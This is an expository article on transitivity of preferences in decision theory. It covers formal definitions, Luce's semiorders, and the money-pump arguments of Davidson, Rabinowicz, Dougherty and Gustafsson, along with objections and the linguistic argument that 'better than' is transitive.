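# Transitive preferences and how they change with learning and reflection

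## What a transitive preference ordering is

A preference is a comparison between options, so someone who dislikes both tea and coffee can still prefer tea to coffee. Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Most formal theories of rational choice in economics, philosophy and psychology start by assuming that preferences are transitive. Scholars have long disputed whether reason requires transitivity and whether people's actual preferences are transitive.

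Preferences can violate transitivity even when each comparison makes sense on its own. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a scholar in 1955 with three contracts available: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The scholar prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in rank costs only $500. But the $1,000 difference in pay between A and C outweighs the difference in prestige, so the scholar prefers C to A, and the three preferences form a cycle.

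The circle arises if someone chooses the better-paid post when the salaries differ by more than $500 and the higher-ranked post otherwise. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who follows a rule of this form. The employer cares far more about intelligence than about experience but knows that test scores are unreliable, so he picks the applicant with the higher IQ score only when the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower scores have more experience. The employer will choose 120 over 122 and 122 over 124, but 124 over 120.

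### Definitions

Decision theorists usually begin with weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard definitions of the other two relations:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- Indifference, A ∼ B: A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

Theorists then place conditions on weak preference:

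- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Acyclicity: no series of strict preferences leads back to its start, as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A does.

A ranking that is both complete and transitive is a preference ordering. It may contain ties.

The smallest possible cycle of strict preferences has three options. By the definition of strict preference, nobody can strictly prefer A to itself, or strictly prefer both A to B and B to A, because either would require the same weak preference both to hold and to fail.

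Transitivity is defined for weak preference, but it makes strict preference transitive too. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Transitivity gives A ≽ C. If C ≽ A also held, then C ≽ A and A ≽ B would give C ≽ B, which contradicts B ≻ C. So C ≽ A fails, and A ≻ C. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows why a strict cycle must also break transitivity of weak preference. The scholar who holds A ≻ B and B ≻ C also holds A ≽ B and B ≽ C, so transitivity requires A ≽ C, but C ≻ A rules that out.

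Acyclicity is a weaker condition than transitivity, but if a complete ranking is acyclic, every finite menu still contains at least one option that is as good as any other on it. The scholar's three contracts include no such option, because for each contract the scholar prefers one of the others.

All these definitions require a fixed list of options, and whether preferences count as transitive can depend on how the options are described. Filipović points out that if "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as two different options, any three-way cycle becomes a linear ordering of four: A-against-B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A-against-C. Without limits on such redescription, transitivity would rule out no set of preferences.

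### Ranking by numbers

Numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options. One way is to give each option X a score u(X), equal to the number of options Y, including X itself, for which X ≽ Y. If someone ranks tea first, coffee and juice tied next, and water last, then tea scores 4, coffee and juice score 3 each, and water scores 1.

These scores always reproduce the ranking. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score is at least as high as B's. If A ≽ B fails, then by completeness B ≻ A. Every option that adds a point to A's score then also adds one to B's, and B itself adds a point only to B's score, so B's score is higher. The scores are therefore an ordinal utility function u, for which A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 100, 7, 7 and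 0 would represent the four drinks just as well.

Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and held that people prefer whatever gives them more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Vilfredo Pareto reversed this explanation at the start of the twentieth century by starting from preferences instead. He argued that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons because nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. On the modern view, a utility function is a way of writing down preferences.

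Tversky states that preferences must be transitive to have an ordinal utility scale, and that a complete, transitive ranking always has one if the options are finite in number or countable, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, credits the countable case to the mathematician Georg Cantor. With uncountably many options, such a ranking may have no utility scale. For example, ordering the points of a plane by their first coordinate, and using the second only to break ties, gives a complete and transitive ranking that no utility function represents.

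Even with only three contracts, no scores can represent the scholar's preferences, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself. Any theory in which each option has a single number and the agent prefers the option with the larger number therefore rules out cycles.

### Failures without a cycle

A strict cycle is the plainest violation of transitivity, but transitivity can fail with no cycle anywhere. One way concerns indifference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that the usual theory requires people to discriminate perfectly between levels of utility, which they cannot do. His example, which Suzuki quotes, involves a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Prepare 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the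 one before. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, 400 such steps would make him indifferent between the first cup and the last, and he is not. (Later versions of the story add the sugar a grain at a time.)

Luce's remedy keeps the numbers and adds a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference: A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + δ. Suppose that the drinker notices only differences of more than half a cube. He is then indifferent between cup 0 and cup 50, and between cup 50 and cup 100, but prefers cup 0 to cup 100. Suzuki sets out the theorem, due to Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, that identifies which strict preferences over a finite set fit such a model. Besides the requirement that nobody prefers an option to itself, there are two conditions:

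- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then for any fourth option z, either w ≻ z or z ≻ y. The distance from w to y exceeds two thresholds, so z must lie more than one threshold from at least one of them.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x. The two gaps add up to more than two thresholds, and they still do after x and z change places, so at least one of the new gaps must exceed one threshold.

Strict preference remains transitive in this model, so the failure is mild, but whether the drinker treats two cups alike depends on which other cups are offered. If offered only cups 50 and 100, he would accept either. If cup 0 is also offered, he would still accept cup 50 but not cup 100, because he prefers cup 0 to cup 100.

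A second consideration can also turn mild failures of this kind into a full cycle. Gustafsson's coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so prefers the smaller amount for the sake of health. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Like Tversky's employer, the drinker uses one criterion for large differences and another for differences too small to notice or trust.

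Transitivity can also fail because a comparison is missing. Gustafsson gives the example of a person who prefers neither an apple nor an orange to the other, yet is not indifferent between them. He calls this a preferential gap. A small improvement distinguishes it from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer an apple plus a penny to the orange, while a person who cannot compare the two fruits may well still have no preference.

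A missing preference between two options violates completeness, but it violates transitivity only if the agent's other preferences imply the missing one. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) describes this pattern, in which a person chooses x over y and y over z but makes no choice when offered x and z. These preferences contain no cycle, but they are still intransitive because transitivity requires x ≽ z, which does not hold.

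Some gaps in a person's preferences exist only because the person has not yet thought the matter through, and reflection would close them in one definite way. Others could close in several ways, and the person's present attitudes do not determine which. Some may never close. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia is someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

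In practice these failures are easy to confuse, because many experiments require an answer to every question. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z, but has not ranked x against z, may pick z when forced to choose between x and z. The record then shows a cycle that was not in the person's preferences. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suspected in 1957 that many observed intransitivities arise in this way, and Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore let their participants put off a choice at a small cost. Real cycles can also be explained away. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak observed in 1959 that one could interpret every inconsistency, even A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, as indifference, but they expected that this would make indifference turn up everywhere.

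### How often chance produces a cycle

Three options make three pairs. If a person must choose one option from each pair, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of them match the six ways of ranking three options, and the other two are cycles that run in opposite directions.

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| A | C | A | A ≻ C ≻ B |
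| B | B | A | B ≻ A ≻ C |
| B | B | C | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| A | C | C | C ≻ A ≻ B |
| B | C | C | C ≻ B ≻ A |
| A | B | C | Cycle: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A |
| B | C | A | Cycle: A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A |

Someone who chose between each pair of options by tossing a fair coin would produce every pattern equally often, so any three options would form a cycle 25% of the time. The baseline for any claim about transitivity is therefore 75% of triples, and finding that 80% of someone's triples are transitive is weak evidence of an ordering. With more options, full transitivity is less likely to arise by chance. Five options make ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns, of which only 120 are fully transitive, so coin tosses would produce one of those about 12% of the time.

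Cycles also appear in the choices of people who do have an ordering but make mistakes. If a person whose true ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C picks the wrong option with probability e on each pair, independently, the chance of a cyclic pattern is e(1 − e). With a mistake on one pair in ten, that is 9%. A single observed cycle is therefore weak evidence that a person has no ordering. The direction of repeated cycles is more informative. As Tversky noted, random choice should produce violations equally often in both directions, whereas a rule like the employer's produces them in only one.

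### Judgement and choice

So far "prefers" and "chooses" have been used interchangeably, but theorists disagree about whether they should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains preferring A to B as considering A more desirable or more choice-worthy, and notes that the meaning of this is debatable. Some theorists treat a preference as a judgement, a state of mind that may or may not lead to action, while others treat it as a disposition to choose or simply a pattern in choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states.

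Those who think preferences are states of mind point out that people have preferences between things they could never choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another. They add that choices also depend on beliefs. A student's choice of a degree course depends on what the student expects it to lead to, so the choice alone does not reveal what the student values. Defenders of the choice-based account reply that economics is not meant to describe mental processes, and that its theories require only regularities in choice.

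One of the encyclopedia's examples shows how choice can differ from preference. Erna, a dinner guest, declines the last apple in the basket out of politeness. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. The orange would change her choice between the apple and nothing, even though she likes apples just as much as before.

The distinction between judgements and choices affects what counts as a violation of transitivity. A person can sincerely judge A better than B, B better than C and C better than A without ever acting on those judgements, and someone whose judgements are transitive can still make a cycle of choices out of inattention or politeness. Behavioural experiments observe choices, while many of the philosophical arguments concern judgements, so using evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other requires an assumption about how they are connected.

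### A cycle and a change of mind

An agent's preferences form a cycle only if the agent holds them all at the same time. For example, the scholar might rank the contracts A ≻ B ≻ C in the morning, and report preferring A to B and B to C. Over lunch the scholar learns that the rent has gone up, and by the afternoon the ranking is C ≻ A ≻ B. When asked about A and C, the scholar now picks C. Together, the three answers look like a cycle, but the scholar had a complete and transitive ordering both before and after lunch.

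Besides new information, shifts in tastes and values can change preferences, and someone may revise a ranking because it turned out to be inconsistent. Transitivity is a condition on preferences at a single time and does not limit how they may change over time. According to a standard argument, an agent with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. This argument rests on the assumption that the agent keeps the same cyclic preferences throughout the trades. Gustafsson states that the agents in his decision problems do not revise their preferences partway through.

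Experimenters cannot ask all their questions at once, so an observed cycle may reflect a change of mind between questions. It may also reflect momentary fluctuation in how a person evaluates the options. Tversky observed that people who face the same pair repeatedly often choose differently from one occasion to the next, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed. He attributed this to such fluctuation, and proposed to count x as preferred to y only when a person chooses x more than half the time. Repeating the questions helps to separate the possibilities. A lasting cycle should recur in the same direction, a change of mind should leave the later answers consistent with one another, and fluctuation should produce different answers to the same pair.

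## The money-pump argument

The best-known argument for transitivity is that a person with cyclic preferences will pay for one trade after another and end up with what he had at the start. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published it in 1955. Their example, which they credited to Norman Dalkey, is about Mr. S, the scholar with three contracts. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes the scene. The head of department knows that Mr. S prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, and lets him switch for $25. Mr. S pays another $25 to move up to the full professorship. As Mr. S is leaving, the head of department remembers that he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, and offers to arrange that too.

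Ward Edwards and colleagues gave the story its standard form and the name "money pump" in 1965. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, Davidson and his co-authors may not have been trying to show a sure loss. They may have meant only that Mr. S would regret any contract he chose, because he would always prefer one of the others. Gustafsson later developed that reading into a separate argument.

### The standard pump

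Suppose an agent has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and owns A. A trader makes three offers in turn.

| Offer | Preference in its favour | Holding after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| C for A | C ≻ A | C |
| B for C | B ≻ C | B |
| A for B and €1 | A less €1 ≻ B | A less €1 |

An agent that judges each offer on its own accepts all three. It then owns A again and has one euro less. If its preferences don't change as its money runs down, the trader can repeat the series until the money is gone.

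The argument has four premises:

- The agent trades on its preferences. When it can swap what it has for something it prefers, it does.
- It will pay a small sum for what it prefers.
- The trades leave it worse off by its own lights, because it prefers A to A less €1.
- Rational preferences do not lead an agent to such a result.

The premise about payment assumes that anyone who prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so some price is low enough to be worth paying. This could fail for an agent that cares only about whole coins, since even the smallest coin might be too much to pay. In that case, Gustafsson has the agent accept a small probability of paying. The trader is no longer certain to profit, but still risks nothing. The payment doesn't have to be money, as long as the agent gives up something it wants.

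The last premise combines two claims. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, even one that never arises. Gustafsson's reason is that rationality should not depend on luck. He therefore sets aside the objections that such traders are rare, that the losses may be negligible and that cyclic preferences sometimes have good effects. Someone who thinks rationality means doing well in the circumstances one can expect has less reason to accept this premise, and can take the argument to show only a vulnerability that may never matter.

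### What foresight changes

The standard pump works only on an agent that does not look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can use backward induction. It predicts what it would choose at the last step and takes that into account when choosing at the step before.

At the third offer, the agent would pay, because it prefers A less €1 to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A less €1, while declining would leave it with C. The agent prefers C to A, and so presumably also to A less €1, so it would decline the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between C and A. The agent accepts C and stops there, having paid nothing and gained something it prefers to what it had at the start.

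Frederic Schick made the general point in 1986 that someone who sees what is coming can refuse to continue. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2014) describes a simpler form of this reply, in which the agent foresees the final loss and refuses even the first trade. Defenders of the argument cannot answer by assuming that the agent is unaware of the scheme, because Gustafsson accepts that losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. A convincing pump must therefore work on an agent that knows the whole scheme from the start.

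### Pumps that survive foresight

Refusing works against the standard trader because he then goes away. Wlodek Rabinowicz changed this in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) by making the trader persistent. In the version of his pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the trader makes exactly three offers. He offers C if the agent holds A, B if it holds C, and A less €1 if it holds B. If the agent declines, he makes the same offer again. The agent always accepts the last offer, since it prefers what the trader has to what it holds, so the result depends only on its first two answers.

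| First offer | Second offer | Holding before last offer | Last offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts C | Accepts B | B | A less €1 | A less €1 |
| Accepts C | Declines B | C | B | B |
| Declines C | Accepts C | C | B | B |
| Declines C | Declines C | A | C | C |

If the agent accepted C at the first offer, its second decision is between A less €1 and B. It prefers A less €1, so it accepts. If it declined C, its second decision is between B and C. It prefers B, so it accepts again. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A less €1, and declining it leads to B. Because the agent prefers A less €1 to B, it accepts all three offers. It pays a euro to end up with A, which it already owned, even though it foresaw this outcome.

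This reasoning depends on what the agent believes about itself. To decide about the first offer, the agent must predict what it would do after declining. But the same reasoning implies that declining would be a mistake, and an agent that has just made a mistake may have less reason to trust its later choices. Rabinowicz replied that in such a short series the agent could treat the mistake as an isolated error. Dougherty objected that some agents have little confidence in their own rationality to begin with, and that one branch of the decision tree contains two refusals in a row.

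Gustafsson shows how such doubts could block the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, later mistakes would leave it with C. It should then decline, since declining leads to B. Accepting would therefore be irrational, so all the mistakes it expects would come after an irrational choice. To rule out such expectations, we would have to require agents to trust their own rationality even after they have acted irrationally.

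#### The deluxe pump

Dougherty's own pump doesn't rely on predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. A seller offers her three deals. Jones can give up a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry, a pint of strawberry for one of chocolate, and a pint of chocolate for one of vanilla. She can accept or refuse each deal independently of the others. The table shows how her decision about the first deal affects what she ends up with, where V, S and C stand for pints of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate.

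| Second deal | Third deal | If she accepts the first | If she refuses the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 1 V, 1 S, 1 C, less money | 2 V, 0 S, 1 C |
| Accepts | Refuses | 0 V, 1 S, 2 C, less money | 1 V, 0 S, 2 C |
| Refuses | Accepts | 1 V, 2 S, 0 C, less money | 2 V, 1 S, 0 C |
| Refuses | Refuses | 0 V, 2 S, 1 C, less money | 1 V, 1 S, 1 C |

In every row, accepting the first deal gives her one more pint of strawberry and one fewer of vanilla for a small price, and she prefers that exchange. She should therefore accept the deal, whatever she expects to do later. By the same kind of comparison, she should accept the second and third deals too. She accepts all three and ends with one pint of each flavour, as she began, but with less money.

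The deluxe pump needs two extra premises. The first is that Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has. Dougherty imagines a woman called Smith whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but transitive once she holds at least two. The pump does not work on Smith, and Dougherty sees no way to extend it to her, although he finds her preferences irrational too. The second premise is that a person can hold the options in combination, so the pump also fails for options such as the scholar's contracts, where this is impossible.

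The other premise is that accepting or refusing one deal does not cause Jones to accept or refuse another. If accepting the first deal would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right and refuse the first deal. Dougherty thinks the premise holds as long as her choices don't change her later preferences and she always chooses based only on her preferences.

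#### The upfront pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, kept backward induction but changed the offers. The agent again starts with A, but now gets no further offers after accepting one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay €1 and keep A | A less €1 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | Goes on to offer 3 |
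| 3. Swap A for C | C | Keeps A |

At offer 3 the agent would choose C over A, so declining offer 2 would lead to C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept offer 2 and get B. Declining offer 1 would therefore lead to B, and because the agent prefers A less €1 to B, it pays the €1. It could have kept A for free by declining all three offers, but it knows it would not decline them all.

In this pump, backward induction always recommends a step that ends the dealing. The agent therefore needs to trust its own rationality only at points it can reach without a mistake. Gustafsson proves this by contradiction. Suppose the agent could reach all three offers without a mistake. It would take C at offer 3, so declining B at offer 2 would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose it could reach offer 2 without a mistake, but not offer 3. It would take B at offer 2, so declining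 at offer 1 would have been a mistake, again a contradiction. Rationality therefore requires it to pay at once.

The upfront pump works for a cycle of any length and needs one more offer for each additional option. If adding a penny to every option leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the first step.

Arif Ahmed has defended cyclic preferences with a rule called self-regulation. Under this rule, an agent should avoid, where it can, any step that might lead to a result it would not have picked from a list of all possible results. Nobody would pick A less €1 from a list that includes A, so a self-regulating agent declines offer 1. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows this to be irrational, and adds a pump aimed at self-regulation.

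Suppose the agent has a lottery ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. The trader offers to leave the ticket alone if the agent pays him €1. If it declines, he waits for the draw and then offers, for €2, to replace the prize with the one the agent prefers to it: C in place of A, A in place of B, or B in place of C. The agent would accept any of these swaps, so declining gives it equal chances of the three prizes minus €2, while paying gives it the same chances minus €1. If it could also keep the ticket for free, the agent would choose neither outcome. Self-regulation therefore cannot rule out either course, and paying €1 is the better of the two.

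### Sticking to a plan

An agent facing the upfront pump might decide at the start to decline every offer, and then stick to that plan. Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice, in 1990. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his description of it as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", and raises the question of whether people are psychologically capable of it. At offer 3, the agent must keep A to follow its plan, even though it prefers C and can have it.

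Gustafsson suggests that the agent might keep A at that point because its preferences have changed and it now prefers A to everything else on offer. Several philosophers have objected that money-pump arguments should allow for such changes. Gustafsson answers that an agent that has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid a loss has conceded the argument. He adds that the original offers did not include the option of adopting new preferences. A trader could allow it but charge enough to make it unattractive.

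Another possibility is that making a plan removes the ability to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible for ordinary planning, since people can still break their plans. If the agent has some special way to bind itself, as Odysseus did when his crew tied him to the mast, that is also an extra option, and the trader can attach a cost to it.

The agent might also care about keeping to its plans, and so prefer keeping A as planned to breaking the plan by taking C. Gustafsson replies that the agent's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at offer 3, and that it preferred C to A even when it made the plan. He acknowledges that this reply restricts what a rational agent may care about, which a purely formal theory of decision would not do.

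The two sides disagree most directly about the remaining case, an agent that still prefers C, all things considered, but keeps A anyway. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice, and that only what the agent can still reach should affect its decision. A resolute agent can answer that keeping A is better than ending up with A less €1, as it would have without a plan. Gustafsson grants that this is a good reason for making the plan. At offer 3, however, the alternative to A is C, which the agent prefers. His reply assumes that present preferences should decide, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that a plan can itself give a reason to act.

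Johanna Thoma argued in 2020 that money-pump arguments rely on two different standards of success. Backward induction makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to get the best of what is then available. Judging the whole series of choices makes sense if the agent aims to do well by the preferences it had at the start over the results available then. Thoma objects that these standards can conflict. Gustafsson sees no reason to choose between them, because they never conflict for an agent whose preferences meet all the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. When they do conflict, he takes that as evidence against the agent's preferences.

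### Remembering earlier trades

A less demanding reply is that the agent could stop the pump by remembering what it has given up. At the last offer of the standard pump, it chooses between B and A minus €1. It might normally prefer A minus €1, but refuse to pay for A here because it could have kept A for free.

Gustafsson treats the lost chance to keep A as a sunk cost. The agent can no longer get A back for free, so he sees no reason for the loss to affect its choice between the two remaining options. Robert Nozick has questioned whether rational people should always ignore sunk costs, and a critic of the argument could agree with Nozick.

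The agent has a better case at the first offer of the upfront pump, because it still has A. Gustafsson answers that the agent can predict that if it declines, it will later take B, so it should regard A as already lost. The prediction is correct, but the agent would lose A only because of its own cyclic preferences, and it could keep A by declining every offer. Calling this a sunk cost is a loose use of the term, and Gustafsson again relies on his claim that it is irrational to care about being money pumped for its own sake.

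The past does sometimes matter to a choice. In an example that Mark Machina adapted in 1989, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply decide. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give the treat to her. Gustafsson agrees that this is rational, but explains it by the difference between a fair result and an unfair one. He holds that an agent may take the past into account when it changes what the present options are worth, and he denies that having once had a free alternative changes their worth.

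Another objection is that the argument would also count transitive preferences as irrational. Suppose a trader offers a little more money in each of an endless series of trades, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. A person with ordinary, transitive preferences for more money seems bound to accept each trade, and so to lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require this of someone who looks ahead. If it required accepting every later trade, accepting the first would lead to a loss and refusing it would not, so the person should refuse. Here even a rational person has to pass up some sure gain, which is why Gustafsson counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality.

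### Intransitive preferences without a strict cycle

The money pumps described so far depend on a cycle of strict preferences, so they do not work on Luce's coffee drinker, who is indifferent between cups 0 and 50 and between cups 50 and 100 but prefers cup 0 to cup 100.

Gustafsson gives two ways to extend the argument. One is to break the indifferences with small charges. Suppose cup 100 is free, cup 50 costs one cent and cup 0 costs two. The drinker prefers cup 100 to cup 50, because they taste the same to him and cup 100 is cheaper. For the same reason he prefers cup 50 to cup 0. But he can taste the difference between cup 0 and cup 100. If he would pay two cents to have cup 0 instead, he prefers cup 0 to cup 100, and his preferences over the priced cups form a strict cycle.

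This argument assumes that adding a small charge to one of two equally good options always makes it worse than the other, which is a special case of transitivity. Someone indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston might still be indifferent if the trip to Boston cost a dollar. Gustafsson answers that this kind of indifference behaves like a gap in the person's preferences, and he gives a separate money pump for agents with gaps.

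His other method uses bets and does not assume any form of transitivity. It involves three events, exactly one of which will happen, and three bets that pay out in cups of coffee.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet X | Cup 0 | Cup 100 | Cup 50 |
| Bet Y | Cup 100 | Cup 50 | Cup 0 |
| Bet Z | Cup 50 | Cup 0 | Cup 100 |

The drinker prefers X's prize to Y's if event 1 happens, and is indifferent between the prizes otherwise. By a principle of dominance, he should prefer X to Y, because X is at least as good in every event and better in one that might happen. In the same way, he should prefer Y to Z because of event 3, and Z to X because of event 2, so the bets form a strict cycle.

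Gustafsson first published this argument in 2010. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepted the dominance principle but raised two problems with applying it. The milder one is that the probabilities are the agent's own. If the drinker is certain that event 1 will not happen, he has no reason to prefer X to Y, which breaks the cycle. This limits which events a trader can use, but Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the agent thinks all three events could happen, so the problem seems manageable.

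Mongin's more serious objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event happens. He imagines a climber choosing among three mountains without knowing how fit he will be in a year. If he is in excellent shape, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is in mediocre shape, equally horrendous. He will have an intransitive pattern like the coffee drinker's, with one strict preference and two indifferences, only if he is in fair shape. A cycle of three bets needs at least three strict preferences across the events, and the climber has only one. Basing the bets on a roulette wheel would not help, according to Mongin, because the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness whatever colour came up. He concludes that the argument is valid but restricted in scope.

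Gustafsson's 2022 book defines an outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about. One could reply that, on this definition, climbing Mont Blanc when fit and climbing it when unfit are different outcomes, so preferences between outcomes no longer vary with the event. But the bets have to offer the same three outcomes in every event, and no bet can offer a climb in excellent shape in an event where the climber is in mediocre shape. The bets in the table may therefore be impossible to construct for outcomes of this kind.

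Weaker assumptions support a more modest conclusion, that strict preference is transitive. Suppose an agent without gaps in its preferences has A ≻ B ≻ C but is indifferent between A and C. The trader can change offer 3 of the upfront pump to C plus a cent, and let the agent choose between A and C if it declines. C plus a cent is better than C and at least as good as A, so a cautious agent takes it. The agent still prefers B to C plus a cent, and prefers A less a small sum to B, so it pays at the first offer. This argument does not apply to Luce's drinker, whose strict preferences are transitive.

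### Whether the fault is present at a single time

Brian Hedden has argued that a bad series of choices need not show that the agent was irrational at any point. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players can each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and Hedden thinks a single agent at different times may be in the same position. Gustafsson replies that the players face a dilemma only because they want different things. The agent in a money pump has the same preferences at every offer and knows what it has already chosen. A conflict between its earlier and later preferences therefore cannot explain the loss, so the likely cause is the cycle in its preferences.

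If so, it should be possible to find the fault without any trades. In a 2013 paper, Gustafsson imagined Mr. S making a single choice from all three contracts. Whichever he chooses, he prefers one of the others. He has no series of offers to foresee and no plan to keep, so the replies by Schick and McClennen do not apply. On this view, losing money is only a symptom of preferences that cannot guide a choice. The philosopher David Lewis similarly said that when people accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss, their real fault is holding contradictory opinions about what the same transaction is worth.

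Levy objects that the argument assumes a person's preferences between pairs determine what they prefer when all three options are available. Gustafsson had anticipated part of this objection. He answered that we need not know which contract Mr. S would choose, because we can stipulate that he must choose one. Levy replies that this ensures a choice but does not show that Mr. S would be dissatisfied with it. He would be dissatisfied only if he still judged the three contracts by his preferences between pairs.

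Levy gives John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and prefers staying home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would then seem cowardly. When all three options are available, Maurice may happily choose Rome, which seems cultured. One could reply that staying home is a different option when the alternative is mountaineering, so Maurice's preferences are not cyclic. Levy therefore adds a case in which the agent must treat option C as the same whether the alternative is A or B. The agent's preferences between pairs are then cyclic, but when A and B are both available, it may see C differently and contentedly choose A. It could also pick at random. Levy concludes that the one-time version of the argument is no improvement on the original.

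The strength of his objection depends on what a preference is. If preferring C to A is only a disposition to choose C when those are the two options, the preference may no longer hold when B is added. If it is a judgement that C is better than A, adding B gives the agent no obvious reason to withdraw it, and an agent that chooses A takes something it considers worse than an available alternative. The upfront pump avoids this problem because backward induction turns each offer into a choice between two results. But backward induction does this only if the agent disregards options it can no longer reach, and McClennen denies that a rational agent must do that.

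## Whether transitivity is part of what preference and "better than" mean

Defenders of the money-pump argument accept that people can have cyclic preferences and try to show that such preferences are a fault. Two other arguments don't rely on trades or losses. John Broome holds that "better than" is transitive by the logic of comparatives, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, C cannot be better than A. Donald Davidson, who co-wrote the original paper on Mr. S, later argued that we could not attribute preferences at all to someone whose choices showed no transitive order.

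### "Better than" as a comparative

Properties that come in degrees have comparatives, as "red" has "redder than". Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, treats "better than" as the comparative of "good" and holds that it shares the common features of comparatives. If transitivity is one of those features, the argument is short:

- "Better than" is the comparative of "good".
- For any comparative, if x is more F than y and y is more F than z, then x is more F than z.
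- So "better than" is transitive.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, support the premise about comparatives with evidence from ordinary usage. It sounds much like a contradiction to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert. This doesn't seem to be specific to goodness. They quote a 1972 example in which someone invents the word "glof" and says, truly, that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. We know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

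"More westerly" seems to be a comparative that isn't transitive. In a sense, Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York than Istanbul, and Istanbul than Tokyo. Dorr and colleagues reply that the phrase, used this way, has a special meaning as a whole, whereas a real comparative combines the meaning of an adjective with the usual sense of "more". A sceptic could say that "better than" is also a special case. If each thing has a fixed degree of goodness, "A is better than B" can mean that A's degree is higher, which makes "better than" transitive in the same way that utility scores do. This reasoning no longer works if a thing's goodness depends on what we compare it with. Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good*, and Stuart Rachels have argued against the transitivity of betterness.

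Dorr and colleagues do not answer those arguments, but they find the transitivity of comparatives more convincing than the alleged counterexamples. They call the principle valid only in the sense that its instances are necessarily true as long as the words keep the same meaning throughout. They don't claim that everyone who understands the principle must accept it, and they grant that Temkin and Rachels understand it very well. The evidence from usage therefore counts against the sceptics without showing that they are misusing words.

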